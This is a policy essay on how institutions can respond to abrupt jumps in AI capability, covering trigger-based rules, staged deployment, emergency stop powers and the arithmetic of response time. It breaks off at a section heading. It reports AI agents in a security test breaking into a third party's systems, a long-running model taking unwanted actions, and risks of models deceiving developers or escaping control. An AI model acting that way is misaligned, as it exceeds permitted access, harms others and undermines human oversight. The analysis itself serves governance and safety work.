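# Responding to an abrupt jump in AI capability: trigger-based rules, staged deployment and emergency powers

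## What an abrupt jump is and what a response must do

An abrupt jump in AI capability, which some writers call a phase shift, is a rise in what AI systems can do that happens faster than the responsible institutions, mostly legislatures, regulators and AI companies, can respond. The worry is that a model might gain the ability to help build a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems or act outside human control before anyone has the rules, evidence or legal authority to respond. Three designs are meant to put these in place beforehand. Trigger-based rules take effect when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Staged deployment widens access to a model step by step, and emergency stop powers let an authority order a halt to a model's training, use or release.

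### From training to release

All three designs concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units are connected. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate this with tests until it behaves as they want.

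The developer's own staff often use the new model before anyone outside does, which is called internal deployment. Customers get access later, usually through an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers. Some developers instead publish the model's weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because anyone may have kept a copy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document from November 2026, divides safeguards among the same stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI staff can let a model in internal deployment use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the document. Concern can start even earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed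 preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced that only a limited set of partner organisations would get access, for defensive cybersecurity. The model had by then been in use inside the company for six weeks, and a law that applied only at public release would not have covered it.

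Developers and outside bodies run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or important. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, starts from an ideal experiment in which determined novices get some money, basic equipment and the model, and evaluators see whether they succeed in making a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so evaluators use substitutes. They sometimes use laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often they use sets of questions that are far easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably not dangerous in that respect, but passing them leaves open whether it is.

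Tests also have to get harder as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked cyber abilities since 2023. Its evaluators began with questions in a chat window, then moved to "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden item, and later to simulated attacks with many stages. Even a careful test can underestimate a model, because a different prompt, more tools or further training may bring out an ability that the testers missed. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer between the level that triggers a rule and the level at which serious harm becomes possible.

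### A leap, an acceleration and a late discovery

People use "sudden jump" for three different events. One is a sharp improvement in a single skill from one model version to the next. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often Anthropic's models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

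Steady progress can produce an abrupt jump when a task has many steps. If an attack needs 20 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in a hundred attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds about 36 times in a hundred.

The size of the Mythos leap is debatable. The AI Security Institute tested the model itself and found a step up, though in a field where performance was already rising fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records a stronger complaint from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If that is right, Anthropic's model was less exceptional than it looked in April, but the policy problem is worse, because a company that holds back its own model gains little time if a rival soon releases an equal one.

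A leap mainly strains assessment and decision-making. The developer can see that something has changed, but safeguards and rules for the new skill may not exist, and someone has to decide what to do within weeks. Anthropic's most important decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release, and the company notes that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written safety framework.

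A lasting acceleration changes the pace of all later progress. The leading example is AI that speeds up AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, adding to the research workforce, which then builds better systems that add to it again. Shortages of computing power for experiments work against this loop, as does the tendency of research to get harder as the easy ideas run out. If the loop overcomes these limits, years of progress could take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They do not think productivity gains have reached that point, but the automation is well under way. In March 2026, AI systems at Anthropic did 1% of the research and development work on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August they did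 26%.

Even the developer can find it hard to tell a jump from an acceleration. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend and attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

An acceleration in AI progress makes a response harder to keep up to date. A regulator who needs six months to judge a model can cope while models improve slowly. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, so the same regulator's verdict would arrive after about five years' worth of progress. Thresholds, tests and the terms of a pause would become outdated in the same way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation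 RAND, that annual assessments would be too slow. They propose reassessing when observable signs appear, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

In a late discovery, a model already has an ability before people learn of it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a case of this sort, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long, open-ended tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not caught. The persistence that let the model work on hard problems also gave it more chances to take actions nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access and later restored it in limited form (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026). OpenAI had discovered a behavior more than a skill. Anthropic came closer to missing a skill, because late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it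 found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

The main difficulty in this case is detecting the jump, and late detection limits the possible responses. The model may already have many users by the time someone discovers the jump. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

### Why ordinary lawmaking comes late

A bill needs drafting, hearings and votes. An agency then often has to write detailed rules, which companies can challenge in court. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He grants that the slowness has a purpose, since governments hold serious powers and should rarely use them hastily.

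Starting earlier does not solve the problem, because while people can still control a young technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980, writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens because technologies become entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that people and institutions arrange their affairs around a technology, and that those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

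By Amodei's account, Anthropic's own lobbying followed this pattern. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought detailed legislation would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it supported laws that required only disclosure. By 2026 it wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block releases, and Amodei feared that official action was already at least a year behind.

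An abrupt jump makes the dilemma worse because lawmakers get little warning of the danger and the new model can become entrenched almost immediately. A developer's research may come to depend on the model within weeks, and published weights cannot be recalled. The period in which lawmakers know enough and can still act could be shorter than a legislative session.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. He wanted people to make decisions they could correct later, keep several technical options open, and choose technologies that tolerate error. Preparing a response in advance applies part of this advice. Lawmakers settle the procedure while change is still easy, and later evidence determines when it applies. They still have to guess which abilities will matter. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important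 risks may be ones nobody has thought of. But he argues that quite different threats often call for the same protection, such as strong security for model weights, so a partly wrong guess can still be useful.

### The six links of a response

Whatever its legal form, a response has to complete six steps:

- Detect: someone notices evidence that a model has, or will soon have, a new ability.
- Assess: people with the right expertise judge whether the evidence is sound and how much harm the ability makes possible.
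- Decide: a person or body with authority chooses a measure.
- Act: the measure takes effect on the actual computers, user accounts and copies of the weights.
- Hold: the measure stays in force, against commercial pressure and attempts to get round it, for as long as the danger lasts.
- Resume: work restarts, on conditions that someone has checked.

The response lag is the sum of the delays in the first four links, counted from the moment a model crosses the threshold. If progress uses up the buffer before the lag is over, the response comes too late even when every step goes as planned.

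OpenAI's response to the failures of the long-running model went through the whole chain on a small scale. Monitoring of internal use found the failures, staff judged them serious enough to pause access, and the company restored limited access after building new evaluations. It helped that one company owned the model, ran the monitoring and made the decision. When a government responds, the developer has the evidence, officials have the authority, and the machines may be in a data centre run by another company.

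A design fails if any one link fails. Even an excellent test achieves nothing if nobody has the authority to act on the result, and a lawful order achieves little once the model's weights are public. Moderately reliable links are not enough, because if six links each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### Which links each design supplies

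A trigger-based rule makes the decision in advance. It usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, which AI companies began to adopt in late 2023. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work stops until they are. The rule also largely settles when work may resume, because the missing safeguards define the condition for restarting. Detection and assessment have to come from evaluations, and enforcement has to come from another source. In the latest proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

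Staged deployment lets a developer detect and assess a jump, because each stage yields evidence from a limited group of users before a larger group gets access. It also makes holding easier, because access stays where it is if the evidence is bad or just slow to arrive, without anyone having to persuade others to stop. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview first to staff and then to selected partners, and went no further while it worked on safeguards for later models. Staged deployment is weakest during internal use and after the weights are published. Chan and colleagues observe that companies first use their research-automating systems internally, where current reporting rules either give inadequate coverage or do not specify what to report. Once a developer publishes the weights, it has no further stage to withhold.

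An emergency stop power lets a government act when a developer cannot or will not stop on its own, and the force of law helps keep the stop in place. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's deployment if outside testing pointed to unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, with protections against political favouritism. A broader power could cover dangers that no rule had listed, but would be easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Neither power gives officials a way to detect danger, and much of the evidence they need to know what to halt is inside the company that would receive the order.

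## How much time a response would have

The time available for a response depends on the size of the buffer between the threshold and the danger level, and on how quickly AI progress crosses that buffer.

### The buffer rule

Suppose the response lag, from the crossing of the threshold to the moment a measure takes effect, is 12 weeks. That is optimistic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took just over 12 weeks from the first day of work to publication, and it covered only one company and only the "assess" step of the response.

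Let s be the speed of progress as a multiple of today's pace, where "today" is the day someone sets the threshold. At s = 1, a 12-week lag uses up 12 weeks of today's progress. At s = 2 it uses up 24 weeks, and at s = 10 it uses up 120 weeks, which is more than two years. A lag of L weeks therefore uses up s × L weeks of today's progress, and the buffer B, in the same unit, must be at least that large:

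B ≥ s × L

The rule can be rearranged as L ≤ B / s, which gives the longest lag a given buffer allows. With a buffer of 26 weeks of today's progress, a regulator has 13 weeks to respond at s = 2 and about 18 days at s = 10.

A legislature that cannot shorten the lag can enlarge the buffer by setting the threshold lower. However, a lower threshold also covers models that are nowhere near dangerous, and their developers bear the cost of complying. If the threshold has to be set more than two years of progress below the danger level, models already in use may be above it.

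New abilities arrive with new versions, as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking Firefox did, but the rule assumes that ability rises smoothly. If a new version is already well past the threshold when it arrives, part of the buffer is gone before the response begins. The buffer must therefore also cover the largest jump a single version is likely to make. If J is the size of that jump, the rule becomes B ≥ J + s × L.

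### How fast progress is now

METR's investigation is the most detailed public evidence on s. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

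METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

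The number depends on the method used to calculate it. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do. METR adds that the estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or too low because some growth rates have risen again recently (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

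METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret.

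Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said explaining the speed-up in detail could give others a road map for going faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster research would leave everyone less time to respond. But a legislature that has to set a buffer now has only a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. A 12-week lag could therefore cover anything from about 16 to 36 weeks of progress at the earlier pace.

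Outsiders also see less of the acceleration than insiders do. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it includes the latest unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. A 12-week response to the first would have ended around the time the company finished the third. Anthropic's own public account also lagged. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

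Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress since 2023 and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. If a new technique explains the change, s may stay at its new level for years, but it may keep climbing if the cause is AI-driven research. Epoch AI cautions that several accelerating curves also fit well, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

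Progress on a single test can be much faster than any average. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The scores on the standard setup are the fairer comparison, because the 100% partly reflects the adapted setup.

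Models often reach the ceiling of leading tests within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note. On ARC-AGI-3 they got most of the way there in eight months, so an annual review could have missed the whole rise. The rise shows how hard it is to convert test scores into weeks of progress. A regulator who in March had set a threshold at 20% and placed the danger level at 70% could easily have assumed that the gap would take several years to close. AI progress in general was not necessarily that fast, because a score can rise sharply when models acquire one missing skill.

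### How fast progress could become

All of these measurements come from a period when people still direct the research. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI systems took over all of it. They focus on software because a developer can use a better AI system for further research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. They assume that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

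If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of these automated researchers. The next doubling then has more labour behind it, but it also needs harder ideas, because researchers have used up the easy ones. The quantity r, the returns to research effort, compares these two effects:

- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty wins. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress fades.
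- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the pace stays the same.
- If r is above 1, the extra labour wins. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, for as long as r stays above 1.

In the mathematical version, A is software quality and E is the amount of effective research labour. Software quality grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra labour adds and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, and r is λ/β.

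Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

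The estimates of r only weakly support such a dramatic result. Two of the three 90% credible intervals reach below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so the same data allow for a loop that dies out. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power grew rapidly in the years the historical data cover. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would make r higher. Researchers have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

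Four frictions could slow the loop. The 17-month calculation includes the first, diminishing returns, through r, but leaves out the other three.

The second friction is a shortage of computing power and data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. Chan and colleagues base this point on a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* Its limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not remove this obstacle by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

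Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. METR saw no sign that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would block further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can get round this in mathematics and programming by learning from their own checked attempts, but progress in fields such as biology may still require slow real-world experiments.

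The third friction is tasks that AI cannot yet do. If people still have to do one essential step, that step can delay all the others. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult. The fourth is the time it takes to train a model. A large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result, although developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

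Anthropic's recent record gives a rough idea of how strong the frictions are. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace. Better AI comes from computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up two to three times for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, and researchers need to work four to nine times as fast. After allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that they need to work about ten times as fast, close to the 12 times that employees reported. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

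Cotra fears that this speed-up will compound, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The same arithmetic is also a reason to be cautious about such extrapolations. If ten times the research labour only doubles the pace of progress, the frictions already cancel most of the gain. Making progress ten times faster would take far more labour, which full automation might or might not provide.

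### Reasons to expect more time

The 17 months would begin only with full automation, and forecasts of that date are far apart. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from recent trends that AI systems will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

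Older surveys gave still later dates. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The previous survey, a year earlier, had given 2060. Forecasts that move this much are a poor basis for choosing one value of s. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating them as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. Erdil's numbers support this advice, because a response that works only on the median timeline would not be ready in a case that Erdil gives a one-in-five chance.

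A different argument for more time is that society may change slowly even if AI's abilities rise quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than with a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they reject the belief that superintelligence would simply overcome such limits.

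Much of this argument is persuasive for effects that depend on many people changing how they work. A company may need years to reorganise around a new AI system, and a new drug still needs trials in patients. If a rule is meant to prevent mass unemployment, the slow spread of AI leaves more time to respond. METR's finding also fits the argument, since it covers well-specified tasks and does not show how much faster other abilities are growing.

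Slow adoption is less reassuring about harms that need only a few people. A criminal group with a model that can break into computers does not have to wait for other organisations to adopt it. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one. Slow organisations can make such harms worse, because defenders and regulators work in them too, and their delays are part of the response lag.

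Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Their conclusion holds up even in these cases. Stocks of vaccines and well-maintained software raise the level of ability at which serious harm becomes possible. This enlarges the buffer without lowering the threshold, so harmless models do not face extra rules.

### When progress speeds up during the lag

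The rule B ≥ s × L uses a single value of s for the whole lag. Suppose s is 2 when a model crosses the threshold and rises evenly to 4 over the next 12 weeks. The average is 3, so the lag uses up 36 weeks of progress at today's pace, 50% more than the 24 weeks an official would have calculated at the start. The buffer must therefore cover the lag multiplied by the average speed during it, which nobody knows in advance.

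The model from Chan and colleagues shows how large the error could become. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, even an endless series of doublings fits into 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months, or about 82 weeks. It follows from their equation that the speed t weeks after full automation is 1 / (1 − t/82). A lag of L weeks that begins at speed s then uses up 82 × ln[1 / (1 − sL/82)] weeks of today's progress. For a 12-week lag the results are:

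| Speed when the model crosses the threshold | Weeks of today's progress used up if the speed stays constant | Weeks used up if the speed rises as in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 60 | 108 |
| 10 | 120 | no finite number |

At low speeds the simple rule is nearly right. At s = 5 it gives little more than half the buffer the model requires. At s = 10 the speed in the model becomes infinite after about eight weeks, before the response has taken effect. Chan and colleagues stress that this could not happen in reality, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. The equation is therefore no longer useful by the last row.

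Someone who sets a threshold can allow for acceleration by basing the buffer on the speed of progress expected at the end of the lag. This errs on the side of safety, but the buffer may be impossibly large. Shortening the lag helps more, because it also leaves less time for progress to speed up. At s = 5 in the model, cutting the lag from 12 weeks to four reduces the necessary buffer from 108 weeks to about 23. Even at s = 10, a four-week response would need a buffer of about 55 weeks, which is large but finite.

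## Choosing what sets off the rule

The buffer calculation counts time from when a model crosses a threshold, so whoever writes the rule must decide what to measure. A good trigger gives warning before the danger arrives, is hard to avoid, and doesn't apply to harmless models. Every trigger now in use falls short on at least one of these criteria.

### Compute and money

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, a California law from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. The European figure is about a month's work for 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Developers plan such runs well ahead, so the rule can apply before the model exists, without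 any testing. A developer can avoid the rule by ending a run just below the threshold.

The larger weakness of a compute threshold is that developers can train more capable models with the same compute each year. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, then in about 15 months (4.5 × log₂10) developers will need only 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today, which is far below California's threshold.

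Fine-tuning after the main training run adds to the problem because it can make a model much more capable for comparatively little compute. Both laws count the operations a developer spends on fine-tuning, but not the tools a customer later connects to the model or the extra time it spends reasoning before it answers. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records one way to deal with both gaps. From October 2024, the company's schedule called for new tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. At the 4.5-month doubling rate, better software alone would produce the fourfold rise in nine months.

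Revenue and training cost are cruder triggers. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Accountants can check these figures, and the thresholds spare small firms. However, a well-funded laboratory with no products could build a frontier model with almost no revenue. Training cost is more closely related to the danger, but a developer can understate it by counting only the final training run and not the experiments that led to it.

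### Abilities, risks and incidents

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so a small but dangerous model can cross it. But the trigger fires only when somebody runs the right test, which may be weeks after training ends. A developer that wants to avoid crossing the threshold can test half-heartedly, and an outsider may struggle to tell.

A trigger based on estimated risk also accounts for how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The same model is less dangerous in a world with good vaccines, and only a risk estimate takes that into account. But each factor in the estimate is a judgement that an interested party can argue down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the UK's national risk assessment as an example of how such estimates fail. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years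 away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Novel dangers from AI can fall outside both limits simply because nobody knows how likely they are.

An incident is a harm or near miss that has already happened. It comes later than the other triggers and is the hardest to dismiss. In 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks. The pause covered some training of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, so an incident can lead to action on models that no test has flagged. A developer can weaken this trigger by not looking for incidents or by classing them as minor, so much depends on legal definitions such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act.

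### The rate of progress

Anthropic's policy also has a trigger based on the speed of AI progress. Its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic compares this pace with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations.

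Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may appear. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

A rate trigger is not tied to any particular skill, so it can warn of dangers that nobody has listed. But it needs a baseline and an index of progress, and a developer can choose both to suit itself. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

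The triggers also behave differently in the three kinds of jump:

| Trigger | Sharp leap | Lasting acceleration | Late discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fires only if the training run was large enough | Misses gains from better algorithms | May already have fired, since nobody has to find the ability first |
| Money | Unrelated to the leap | Follows sales or budgets, which may lag | May already have fired for a rich developer |
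| Capability | Fires if a test covers the new skill | Needs ever more frequent and harder tests | Fires only after someone finds the ability |
| Estimated risk | Fires after experts revise the estimate | Estimates quickly go out of date | Stays too low until the discovery |
| Incident | Fires after the first harm or near miss | Fires after harm, when the next model may be ready | Often reveals the ability |
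| Rate of progress | May treat one leap as noise | Made for this case | Misses abilities that the index leaves out |

### Karnofsky's tripwires

Anyone who prefers capability thresholds must choose which capabilities should have one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) was an early attempt to justify this choice, which company policies had mostly not done. It proposes five criteria for a good threshold, or tripwire.

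The capability must have a plausible route to very large damage. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. These estimates should account for society's likely countermeasures. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, for example, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first cases. The risk must also be hard to reduce. If a quick, cheap fix exists, developers should adopt it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. Finally, the capability should be one that might appear fairly soon.

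Finally, the description must be precise enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky would then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. A limit eval also guides the design of easier tests, each of which can check one skill that the limit eval requires.

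Six tripwires came out of this exercise:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect;
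- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky left some dangers off his list of tripwires because a tripwire already on it would give warning of them. For example, developers are likely to automate AI research before research in robotics or surveillance, so the tripwire for automated AI research partly covers the other two.

He called the result a sketch. None of the routes to harm had an in-depth public analysis behind it, and he thought the case for very large damage was weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some others. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in AI companies. The tripwires he chose have held up fairly well. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI reported crossing a threshold close to one of the six, for finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic reported crossing one close to another,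 for accelerating AI research.

### The thresholds companies use

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer policies cover persuasion, self-replication or models that deceive their developers. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but xAI and Magic rely heavily on test scores.

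OpenAI uses two capability levels. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards while it is still in development. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, so they always have a next threshold to watch for.

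The companies' definitions are hard to compare, even for the same danger. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft considers how much the model helps people with different levels of training. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

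### One threshold in full

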